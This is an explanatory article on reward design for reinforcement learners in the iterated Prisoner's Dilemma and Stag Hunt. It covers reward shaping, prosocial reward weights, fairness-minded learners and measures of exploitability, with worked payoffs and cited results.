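# Reward design for learning agents that opponents may exploit

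## Temptation and exploitation in a repeated dilemma

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the smallest example, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player who defects on a cooperator gets the temptation payoff T, two cooperators get R each, two defectors get P each, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets the sucker's payoff S. The values here are T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, as in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017).

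| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | agent 3, other 3 | agent 0, other 4 |
| Agent defects | agent 4, other 0 | agent 1, other 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other player does: 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Leibo and colleagues call the first motive for defecting greed and the second fear, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

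In a single round, defection is the only sensible selfish choice. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players meet round after round, and each can react to what the other did. A learning agent can then go wrong in two ways. An agent that maximises its own payoff learns to defect against a partner who always cooperates, because it gets 4 a round instead of 3, while the partner's payoff falls from 3 to 0. If the designer instead produces an agent that always cooperates, a defector gets 4 a round and the agent gets 0, when the agent could have had 1 by defecting.

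### The terms

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, a number it receives after each action. The agent's owner judges it by the game reward, which is the payoff from the table. The agent learns to maximise the training reward, which the designer may make different from the game reward.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It assigns a probability to each action in every state, meaning the situation as the agent observes it. In the iterated game, the state is often just the two moves of the previous round. A policy without randomness then specifies one action for each of that round's four possible outcomes. The discount factor g, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. A reward one round ahead is multiplied by g, and a reward two rounds ahead by g². One can also read g as the probability that there will be another round.

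The action value, or Q-value, Q(s,a), is the discounted total an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy afterwards. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the Q-values under the best policy. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give its update as

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + g · max Q(s′,a′)]

where r is the reward just received, s′ the state that follows and α the learning rate, the share of the old estimate that new experience overwrites. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest Q-value and now and then explores another.

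A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. A Markov game extends these ideas to settings where several agents act in a shared state, and their joint action determines the next state and each agent's reward.

### Tit-for-tat and the threshold of one third

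Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If its partner defects once and then goes back to cooperating, only two rounds change. Cooperating in both gives the partner 3 + 3g, where g is the weight on the next round's payoff. Defecting gives 4 and then 0, because tit-for-tat retaliates just as the partner returns to cooperation. Cooperating is at least as good when 3 + 3g ≥ 4, that is, when g is at least 1/3.

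Permanent defection gives the same answer. Cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − g), while defecting for ever is worth 4 + g/(1 − g), and these are equal at g = 1/3. The totals are 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting at g = 0.5, and 3.75 and 4.25 at g = 0.2. The general threshold for permanent defection is (T − R)/(T − P). *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) predicts that two learners will defect unconditionally when g is below this threshold. The threshold shows which strategy earns more reward, but a learner may not find that strategy. In one of the paper's simulations, the threshold was 2/5 and g was only 0.2, yet the learner arrived at grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and never cooperates again, because some states had come up too rarely for the Q-values to converge.

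Tit-for-tat loses one point to a permanent defector in the first round and nothing after that. It cooperates with cooperators and with copies of itself, and it is simple enough for a partner to understand. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, take these strengths as the standard an artificial agent should meet.

Tit-for-tat also has weaknesses. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating, so each alternates between payoffs of 4 and 0 and averages 2 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. A generous version that sometimes forgives a defection escapes this cycle. Another weakness is that always cooperating is a best response to tit-for-tat, so a learner that trains only against tit-for-tat has no incentive to learn to retaliate and may be helpless against a defector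 after training.

### Why naive learners tend to defect

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested a range of Q-learners against tit-for-tat and against each other. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but other learners were much harder opponents because each learner's adaptation kept changing the value of the other's actions. Agents with longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration did best. Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-agent Q-learning*, report that agents with no memory of past rounds always learned to defect in the same experiments.

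Waltman and Kaymak give the usual explanation for mutual defection. Once both agents stop changing, each faces a fixed environment, where Q-learning finds a best response to the other player. So if the agents settle at all, they settle in a Nash equilibrium. Players without memory cannot punish a defection, so their only equilibrium is mutual defection.

Memory adds cooperative equilibria but does not guarantee that learners reach them. The difficulty lies in what the literature calls a naive learner, one that improves its own reward while treating the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, define it by its update rule. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the adjustable parameters of the two policies and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the first agent's expected discounted reward. At each step the agent moves uphill:

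θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁

where δ is the step size. The derivative holds θ₂ constant, although the other agent is about to change θ₂ in response to the very play this update alters. The rule has no term for that effect. In 50 training runs where agents had exact derivatives, naive pairs went to mutual defection.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, study players who cooperate with probability p after the other player cooperates and with probability q after the other player defects. The difference p − q measures how strongly a player reciprocates. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Each extra unit of cooperation then loses the player c and brings back b(p − q), where p and q belong to the *other* player. Cooperating more therefore raises a player's payoff only if the other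 player's p − q exceeds c/b.

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, c is 1 and b is 3, so the threshold is again 1/3. The two thresholds match because the discount factor shrinks a return that is certain but late, imperfect reciprocity shrinks one that is only probable, and in both cases the reduced return on a point given up must be worth at least a point. If p and q are uniform random draws, p − q exceeds 1/3 for only two partners in nine, and a naive learner facing any of the others lowers its own cooperation. Once the other player always defects, p − q is zero and no small increase in cooperation raises the learner's payoff.

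A patient learner can fail in this way. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of learners that remembered one round and started as though both had just cooperated. Each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round, far above any threshold discussed so far. Cooperation emerged robustly only when the temptation was so low that the game was no longer a dilemma. The sucker's payoff in their game was harsher than the one here, which made defection safer, but the cooperative strategies were all available to the learners.

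Still, mutual defection is only a tendency, and Waltman and Kaymak found an exception even among players with no memory. In their analysis, an agent's estimate for each action is the last payoff that action brought, and exploration is vanishingly rare. Agents end in mutual defection if they explore uniformly at random, but they end in mutual cooperation whenever R − P > 2(P − S) if they explore an action less often the more payoff they expect to lose by it. This is because mutual cooperation ends when one agent explores despite a large expected loss, while mutual defection ends only when both agents explore in the same round, each with a smaller expected loss. With the payoffs used here, both sides of the inequality equal 2, and the pair spends a third of its time cooperating.

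Q-learners that see the previous round can do better. *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that agents cooperate at high rates when they overwrite old experience slowly and give future rewards a large weight, and defect otherwise. The cooperative pairs play something close to win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, in which an agent repeats its last move if the reward was high and switches if it was not. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning can converge to Pavlov in self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself.

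Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) review this work in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* and also tie cooperation to long memory and a long horizon. However, their map of when two learners cooperate is for a mild dilemma. On a scale where mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, defecting on a cooperator adds 0.2 in their dilemma, compared with 0.5 under the payoffs used here.

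Populations of learners can also avoid mutual defection. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners who all played one another. When their learning rates were identical, they all ended in unconditional defection. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, the population reached generous tit-for-tat, because the slow learners were still reciprocating after the fast ones had stopped. An isolated pair does not get this benefit. Adding random noise to the updates led a population with identical rates to cooperate, but a pair still defected. A designer who controls only one agent therefore cannot assume that it will learn within a population that sustains cooperation.

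*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that selfish learners can reach cooperation when they value the future enough. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports that independent learning often ends in mutual defection unless someone modifies the rewards or incentives. Language models trained by reinforcement learning can also end up playing greedily.

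Two learners can cooperate perfectly with each other and still respond badly to other opponents. Suppose both settle on win-stay, lose-shift and training then stops. Against a permanent defector, each agent alternates between cooperating for 0 and defecting for 1, so it averages 0.5, half of what it would get by always defecting. Against an unconditional cooperator, one accidental defection earns a reward of 4, which counts as a win, so the agent keeps defecting.

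### Dilemmas that unfold over many steps

In most real dilemmas, cooperating is a pattern of behavior over time, not a single action. To model this, Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma, a Markov game in which cooperation and defection are policies that agents must learn. To test whether a game qualifies, one takes a cooperative policy and a defecting policy, plays every pairing, and checks whether the average total rewards satisfy the inequalities of a social dilemma.

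Coins, a game that Lerer and Peysakhovich use, shows how this works. Two players move on a five-by-five board where coins appear in either player's colour. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but taking one of the other player's colour costs that player 2. Agents that trained on the sum of both scores learned to leave the other's coins alone, and selfish agents learned to grab everything. The four pairings gave these averages:

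- two cooperators: 68 each
- two selfish agents: 2 each
- a selfish agent against a cooperator: 109 for the selfish agent and −56 for the cooperator

Coins is a severe Prisoner's Dilemma, though no single move is a defection in itself. An agent must also infer from a long run of moves whether its partner is cooperating.

### What the designer can change, and how to test the result

The naive learner trains on the game reward and assumes that its opponent stays fixed, and a designer can change either choice separately. Changing only the reward can remove the temptation to defect. If the agent maximises the sum of both payoffs, cooperating adds 2 points to that sum whatever the other player does, but the agent then cooperates with defectors as well. Changing only the assumption leaves the agent selfish but changes the consequences it expects from its actions. An agent that expects its opponent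 to learn may find that reciprocity or extortion increases its own payoff. An extortionate strategy makes full cooperation the opponent's best response while keeping most of the gain for the agent. Whichever choice the designer changes, the game reward is still the measure of how well the agent did.

Since an agent can look good against one partner and terrible against the next, five opponents are worth trying:

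- a cooperator, who shows whether the agent betrays someone it could have worked with
- a defector, against whom nobody can average more than 1
- a copy of the agent
- a naive learner, which goes on adapting during play
- a learner trained specifically against the agent, which searches for whatever weakness the agent has

Lerer and Peysakhovich use the fixed opponents to define three measures. Safety is the agent's payoff against a defector minus the payoff a defector would get against the same opponent. Self-match is the agent's payoff against a copy of itself. The incentive to cooperate is a partner's payoff from always cooperating with the agent minus its payoff from always defecting. The scores below are for four familiar strategies, using the payoffs given here and averaging over a long game without mistakes.

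| Strategy | Safety | Self-match | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | −0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

Testing an agent against fixed opponents reveals only the weaknesses someone thought to look for, so Lerer and Peysakhovich also froze an agent and trained a new selfish agent against it in Coins. When the frozen agent was a pure cooperator, the selfish agent learned to exploit it.

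"Exploited" can mean three things. An agent may earn less than the payoff it could have guaranteed itself, which is 1 per round in this game. It may earn less than its opponent. Or it may earn less than the 3 per round that mutual cooperation would have brought. Earning less than 3 is weak evidence of exploitation on its own, because two agents that always defect both do so, and neither is taking advantage of the other.

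In this game the standards are nested. Any agent that averages less than 1 also earns less than its opponent, and any agent that earns less than its opponent averages less than 3. The reverse does not hold in either case. Against an opponent who defects every second round, an unconditional cooperator averages 1.5 and the opponent 3.5. The cooperator gets more than the guaranteed 1, but it is exploited under the other two standards, because it earns less than its opponent and less than a fair share of what the two could have earned.

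## A Q-learner shaped towards a cooperative equilibrium

*Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) describes an early attempt to avoid both failures in one agent. It distinguishes followers from leaders. A follower treats its opponent's strategy as fixed and looks for the best response to it. A leader treats its opponent as adaptive and plays so that the opponent does best by cooperating. Q-learning is a follower and tit-for-tat is a leader. A leader and a follower usually do well together, but two leaders or two followers can do badly.

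Babes and colleagues wanted an agent that could both follow and lead. To pass as a follower, it had to average close to 4 a round against an unconditional cooperator, and to pass as a leader, close to 3 against a Q-learner. They used an ordinary Q-learner and changed only its training reward.

### Shaping that leaves the best response alone

Reward shaping means adding rewards during training to guide a learner. It can easily go wrong: an agent that gets a large enough bonus for cooperating becomes an unconditional cooperator. Ng, Harada and Russell described a safer form in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step from s to s′. The Q-learning update becomes

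Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + g·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + g · max Q(s′,a′)]

Over a long game, almost all of the added reward cancels out. The first round adds g·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second round counts for g times as much, so it adds g²·Φ(s₂) − g·Φ(s₁), and the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The same happens to every later potential, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). The agent's discounted total therefore changes by the same amount whatever it does, so the added reward doesn't change which policy is best against a fixed opponent.

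*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that adding the shaping term has the same effect as changing the starting Q-values. Suppose one learner starts with all its Q-values at zero and receives the shaping reward, while a second receives no shaping but starts with Q(s,a) = Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both make the same corrections, because the second learner's estimate of the next state contributes an extra g·Φ(s′) and the estimate it is correcting contributes −Φ(s), which together equal the shaping reward. Their Q-values therefore always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for both actions in a state, so the two learners rank the actions identically and behave alike. Babes and colleagues set the starting values instead of adding the shaping reward.

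For a single learner in a fixed environment, the starting point affects how fast it learns but not what it eventually learns. The starting point can matter more in a game with two learners, because the game can have several equilibria. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proved that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged, and showed that it can change which one the learners reach. In the paper's test game, one agent could choose a safe reward of 9, or a gamble that gave 10 if both agents then picked the same action and −10 if they did not. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate on the 10 in 72% of runs. A helpful potential raised this to 100%, and a misleading one lowered it to 0%, but the agents still settled on the safe 9, which is also an equilibrium. When the extra reward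 was not potential-based, the agents learned to miscoordinate and received −10. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proved that any other form of added reward can change the equilibria of some game.

### Why Pavlov

The next step was to find a cooperative equilibrium to aim for. Q-learners that never stop exploring keep returning to all four states of the game, so they learn the better action in each. If two of them converge, each must be playing a best response after every possible outcome, so their strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium. Two tit-for-tat players are not in such an equilibrium, because forgiving a single defection would yield more reward than continuing the cycle of retaliation.

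Babes and colleagues checked all sixteen deterministic strategies with one round of memory. Only grim trigger, Pavlov and always defecting passed. Grim trigger does poorly when players explore, because one accidental defection leads to mutual defection that lasts until both happen to cooperate in the same round.

In this game, a Pavlov player follows win-stay, lose-shift by cooperating if both players made the same move in the last round and defecting otherwise. Suppose two Pavlov players are cooperating and one defects once, getting 4. Their moves differed, so both defect in the next round and get 1 each. Their moves now match, so both return to cooperating. Over the two rounds, the defector gets 4 + g, compared with 3 + 3g for cooperating throughout. Cooperating is at least as good when g is at least 1/2.

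The comparison is the same after mutual defection, because a Pavlov partner cooperates next. After a round in which the players' moves differed, the partner defects next, so defecting earns the learner 1 instead of 0 and brings both players back to cooperation a round sooner.

The threshold is higher than tit-for-tat's 1/3 because the punishment for defecting is a loss of 2 points in the following round instead of 3. Exploration raises the threshold further. The formula in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* puts the minimum g at about 0.65 for two Pavlov players who each make the wrong move in 5% of rounds.

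With a temptation of 5, defecting yields 5 + g and cooperating yields 3 + 3g, so cooperating is worse for every g below 1. Babes and colleagues note that a cooperative equilibrium then requires two rounds of memory. If the players punished a defection for two rounds, a defector would get 5 + g + g² instead of 3 + 3g + 3g², and cooperating would be better for g above about 0.62. But the players would have to remember two rounds to know when the punishment was over.

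The agent's potentials are the values of the four states when both players use Pavlov. At g = 0.9 and without exploration, a state in which the last moves matched is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and a state in which they differed is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. Both actions in a state start with the same value, so the agent has no initial preference for cooperating.

The Q-learner learns to play Pavlov when its partner does too. After mutual cooperation, cooperating again is worth 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30, which is its starting value, while defecting is worth only 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2. The estimate for defecting therefore falls as soon as the agent tries it. After a mismatch, defecting keeps its value of 28, and the estimate for cooperating falls towards 25.2.

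### The results

Babes and colleagues ran each pairing 1,000 times for 40,000 rounds and averaged the agent's payoff over the last 5,000 rounds of each run. All Q-learners had an exploration rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agents being tested had a learning rate of 0.01, and the Q-learning opponent had a rate of 0.02. The table gives the three reported percentiles (the lowest is the 25th) for play against the Q-learner, and only the middle one for play against an unconditional cooperator.

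| Agent | Against Q-learner: lower | Middle | Upper | Against unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.110 | 3.000 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.926 | 2.930 | 2.933 | 3.000 |
| Plain Q-learning | 1.507 | 2.781 | 2.923 | 3.965 |
| Shaped Q-learning | 2.253 | 2.786 | 2.811 | 3.965 |

The shaped agent did exactly as well as plain Q-learning as a follower, and its advantage as a leader was almost entirely in the low-scoring runs. Shaping raised the lower quartile of the leader's run averages from 1.507 to 2.253, but the medians were nearly equal and the plain learner's upper quartile was higher. So shaping made cooperation more reliable in a setting where plain Q-learners often cooperated anyway.

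Babes and colleagues describe the shaped agent's scores as around 3 at all percentiles, which overstates the lowest score, 2.253. The middle and upper scores are better than they look, because they are about as high as Pavlov allows for a learner that explores. The learner's average of 3.965 against a cooperator implies that it makes its less preferred move in about 3.5% of rounds, slightly less often than an exploration rate of 0.1 should produce. Two Pavlov players who slip that often would average about 2.80, because each slip usually leads to a round of mutual defection.

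Tit-for-tat was still the better leader at every percentile, but the shaped agent comes fairly close to it against a learner and earns nearly a point more against an unconditional cooperator.

### What the success depends on

The shaping works only through the starting values, and experience gradually overwrites them. If the agent repeats one action in one state, each update at these settings closes a thousandth of the gap between its estimate and the true value, so half of the gap is gone after about 700 rounds. The opponent has to discover that cooperation benefits it before too much of the initial bias has disappeared.

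Babes and colleagues acknowledge that if the opponent learns too slowly, the shaped agent becomes a follower and loses the benefit of shaping. They consider this unavoidable for an agent that both leads and follows. They are probably right about this design, since the agent cannot tell a slow learner from an opponent with a fixed strategy. Their table covers only one learning rate for the opponent, so it does not show how slowly the opponent must learn for this to happen.

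Later research supports, with some limits, the idea that starting values matter. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that players who start from constant defection can learn to cooperate, given suitably optimistic starting values. While both players defect, their estimate for defecting falls towards its true value, which is 10 with the payoffs and discount factor used here. If the estimate for cooperating started above 10, it eventually becomes the higher of the two and both players switch. They alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection before learning to keep cooperating. The proof relies on both players sharing one set of Q-values, so that they switch together. The shaped agent of 2008 did not learn under these conditions, because its opponent had separate Q-values that started at zero.

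The starting values also matter outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (2026) reports simulations of a game in which cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Learners that started with the Q-values of win-stay, lose-shift mostly kept that strategy, while those that started at zero usually became unconditional cooperators.

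Over a very long game, the starting values may not matter. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied pairs that never reduce their exploration or learning rates, as in the 2008 experiments. Such pairs keep moving between strategies indefinitely. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that, when learning is slow enough, the share of time a pair spends in each strategy approaches a fixed value regardless of where the pair began. If so, shaping improves only the early part of the game, and lasting cooperation depends on Pavlov being more stable than mutual defection under the chosen payoffs and learning settings.

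The 2008 experiments also did not test the shaped agent against a permanent defector, a copy of itself or an opponent trained to exploit it. Against a defector, the agent should eventually learn to defect and earn close to 1 a round, since shaping does not change the best response. But it would first lose some payoff by repeatedly trying cooperation, because its starting values of 28 and 30 are far above the 10 it can actually get.

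An opponent that understands the learning rule is more worrying. Babes and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably score above 3 against a Q-learner, because it will eventually stop cooperating if it keeps receiving the sucker's payoff. But it may keep cooperating with an opponent that defects only occasionally, as long as its Q-value for cooperating stays higher than its Q-value for defecting. Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, analyse an opponent that infers the learner's Q-values from the moves it observes and chooses its own moves to steer them. Their learners have no memory of past rounds, unlike the shaped agent. However, shaping does not prevent this kind of steering, because it changes the initial Q-values but not how the agent updates them.

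### Whether exploiting a cooperator is a success

Babes and colleagues count a score near 4 against an unconditional cooperator as a success, and it is one when measured by the game reward. The cooperator never changes its strategy, so it won't retaliate, and the agent can't influence how it plays.

At first, the agent does not exploit the cooperator, because defecting from mutual cooperation appears to be worth 29.2, less than the 30 for cooperating. But exploration sometimes leads the agent to defect twice in a row, and it finds that the second defection also earns 4. Its estimates for defecting then climb towards 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, and it loses its initial bias towards cooperation.

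An unconditional cooperator averages about 0.1 against a Q-learner (first row of the table), compared with 3 under mutual cooperation. The combined payoff falls from 6 to about 4.1. Betraying a willing partner is one of this design's two goals, though a designer might want to avoid it.

Potential-based shaping cannot stop the agent from learning to defect against a partner who always cooperates, because shaping leaves the best response to a fixed opponent unchanged. If the owner wants the agent to keep cooperating with such a partner, the training reward has to make defection worse than cooperation.

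## Agents rewarded for the other player's payoff

The simplest reward of that kind pays the agent for the other player's points as well as its own:

training reward = own payoff + w × other player's payoff

At w = 0 the agent is selfish, and at w = 1 it maximises the sum of the two payoffs. The agent makes no new assumptions about its opponent.

### How much weight is enough

Suppose the other player cooperates. Cooperating then brings the agent R + wR and defecting brings T + wS, so the agent prefers to cooperate when

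w > (T − R)/(R − S)

If the other player defects, defecting brings P + wP and cooperating brings S + wT. The agent prefers to defect when

w < (P − S)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, both thresholds are 1/3. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so it changes the training reward by 3w − 1. An agent with a weight of 0.3 defects against everyone, and one with a weight of 0.4 cooperates with everyone. In a single round, a weight high enough to stop the agent from betraying a cooperator therefore also stops it from retaliating against a defector.

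The thresholds separate if R changes and the other payoffs stay the same.

| R | Cooperates with a cooperator if w is above | Defects against a defector if w is below | Behaviour between the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1/7 | 1/3 | matches the partner |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | no such range |
| 2.5 | 3/5 | 1/3 | does the opposite of the partner |

At R = 3.5 and w = 0.2, the agent matches the other player's move, cooperating with cooperators (4.2 for cooperating, 4 for defecting) and defecting against defectors (1.2 for defecting, 0.8 for cooperating). At R = 2.5 and w = 0.5, it defects against cooperators (4 against 3.75) and cooperates with defectors (2 against 1.5), both of which a designer wants to avoid. A weight that produces matching exists only if greed, T − R, is smaller than fear, P − S. The designer therefore has to know the payoffs fairly well before choosing a weight.

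Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure how far a game's incentives are from cooperation. Their measure is the fraction of the total payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff before the best joint outcome becomes an equilibrium. Their formula for the Prisoner's Dilemma gives 1/2 here. Each player's reward is then 1.5 times its own payoff plus 0.5 times the other's, which gives the same weight of 1/3 on the other's payoff relative to its own.

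Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, use the same 4, 3, 1, 0 game to study contracts in which players hand over part of their payoffs. Cooperation becomes the better choice for both players once each hands over more than 1/4 of its payoff to the other. At that threshold, each player keeps 3/4 of its own payoff and receives 1/4 of the other's, so the ratio is again 1/3. But such a contract changes what both players actually earn, so it gives the opponent a reason to cooperate too, whereas changing one agent's training reward leaves the opponent's incentives unchanged.

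In games of many steps, researchers have to find the threshold by experiment. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained selfish agents and then made them exchange a growing share of their rewards. In a seven-player apple-harvesting game, the group's total reward averaged 295 when each agent weighted every other agent's reward at 1/3 of its own. At a weight of 2/5 it averaged 540, the highest average for any weight tested.

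### What changes when the game repeats

The same thresholds apply in repeated play against opponents who do not react. If a partner always cooperates or always defects, each round is a separate choice, so an agent with a weight above 1/3 keeps cooperating with a permanent defector and earns 0 each round. A known last round has a similar effect. Neither player can be rewarded or punished later for what they do in it, so both treat it as a single round, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

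With a partner who reacts, a smaller weight can be enough. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

g ≥ (1 − 3w)/(3 − w)

This gives 1/3 for a selfish agent and 1/7 at w = 0.2. The same expression replaces 1/3 in Wolfe and Plotkin's condition on how strongly a partner must reciprocate before a naive learner cooperates more. If the partner's strategy is random, the chance that it reciprocates strongly enough rises from 22% for a selfish agent to about 37% at w = 0.2. An agent with this weight still defects against a permanent defector, so it becomes somewhat more willing to cooperate without becoming easy to exploit. It also still defects against an unconditional cooperator.

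An agent with a large weight may still retaliate. Suppose an agent with w = 1 has just cooperated while a Pavlov partner defected. Pavlov defects after any round in which the players' moves differed, so if the agent keeps cooperating, the total payoff stays at 4 a round. If the agent defects once, the total drops to 2 for that round, but the partner then cooperates again and the total rises to 6 a round from then on. The agent therefore does better by defecting once if g is above 1/2. It retaliates only to restore cooperation, so it has no reason to punish a partner whose behaviour punishment cannot change.

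### One prosocial agent in a Stag Hunt

Rewarding a single agent for its partner's payoff had its early success in a different game, the Stag Hunt. Two players each choose between hunting a stag, which gives a high payoff only if both hunt, and foraging for mushrooms, which gives a modest payoff regardless of what the other player does. Joint hunting and joint foraging are both Nash equilibria. Selfish learners often settle on foraging because a little doubt about the partner makes hunting look too risky.

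Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked whether a designer who controls only one player can prevent this. Their prosocial agents weighted both payoffs equally (w = 1). Suppose hunting together gives each player 2, foraging gives 1 and hunting alone gives −2. A selfish player hunts only if it thinks its partner will hunt with probability at least 3/4. A prosocial player needs a probability of only 3/8, because its reward for foraging while its partner hunts includes the partner's loss.

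Once the prosocial agent hunts often enough, hunting becomes the partner's best response too, and both end up with a payoff of 2. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising the weight either player puts on the other's payoff enlarges the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. In their two-player simulations, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two.

In groups of five, the benefit depended on which agents played each other. A prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network could greatly raise the chance that everyone hunted, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when all five played each other. In a game where the group's success depended on the lowest effort any player made, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

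Making one agent prosocial also had different effects in two games on a five-by-five grid. In Harvest, picking a young plant gives the picker 1 point, while picking a mature one gives both players 2. One prosocial agent helped because random play often picks mature plants and so reveals the benefit of waiting. It made little difference in a grid version of the Stag Hunt, where the stag moves towards the nearest player. During early exploration, that player usually runs into the stag alone and learns to stay away.

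The result does not carry over to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a selfish partner defects against an agent that always cooperates. In a single round of the version with R = 3.5, an agent with w = 0.2 would match a cooperator, but a selfish partner still defects whatever it expects the agent to do. If both players have this weight, each wants to match the other, which makes their game a Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and suggest conditional cooperation for such cases.

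### Learners that also care about equality

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) tried to protect a learner that values the total payoff from exploitation by also making it averse to unequal payoffs. They call the learner's rule fairness-mediated team learning and compare it with selfish learning.

Both kinds of learner have a strategy with five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. At each learning step, a player considers a random change of at most 0.1 to its strategy. A selfish learner keeps the change if it raises its own payoff against the opponent's current strategy. A fairness-minded learner pursues one of two goals at each step, either raising the total payoff or shrinking the difference between the payoffs. If d is the present difference,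 it pursues the total with probability

exp(−d²/(2σ²))

where σ sets its tolerance of inequality. With σ = 0.1, the value for the main experiments, it always pursues the total when payoffs are equal. The probability falls to 61% at a difference of 0.1, 14% at 0.2 and 1% at 0.3. Neither kind of learner predicts how its opponent will learn, so the design changes the reward and keeps the naive learner's assumption.

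The main game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2. This is somewhat less favourable to cooperation than the 4, 3, 1, 0 game. McAvoy and colleagues started 100,000 pairs from random strategies and let each pair learn until neither player had changed strategy for 10,000 steps. They also ran other games. The table gives the share of runs that came close to the highest possible total payoff.

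| Game (T, R, P, S) | Two selfish learners | Fairness-minded against selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, main version (2, 1, 0, −1) | 6% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, taking turns is best (9, 3, 0, −1) | 5% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, taking turns is worst (5, 4, 3, 0) | 3% | 20% |
| Stag Hunt (4, 5, 2, 1) | 63% | 90% |
| Stag Hunt (3, 4, 2, 0) | 38% | 60% |

In the main game, two selfish learners who both started as permanent defectors never escaped mutual defection, but a fairness-minded learner led a selfish partner out of it. While both defect, their payoffs are equal, so the fairness-minded learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate now and then. At first this leaves it worse off than its partner, so it favours changes that bring their payoffs closer together, and it comes to cooperate more after some outcomes than others. Once the fairness-minded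 learner's strategy rewards cooperation enough, the selfish learner gains by cooperating more, and the two move step by step towards full cooperation.

The third row of the table shows where this fails. When one player cooperates alone, the total is 5, compared with 6 for mutual defection, so a learner rewarded for the total has no incentive to cooperate first. The 4, 3, 1, 0 game avoids this problem because a lone cooperator raises the total from 2 to 4.

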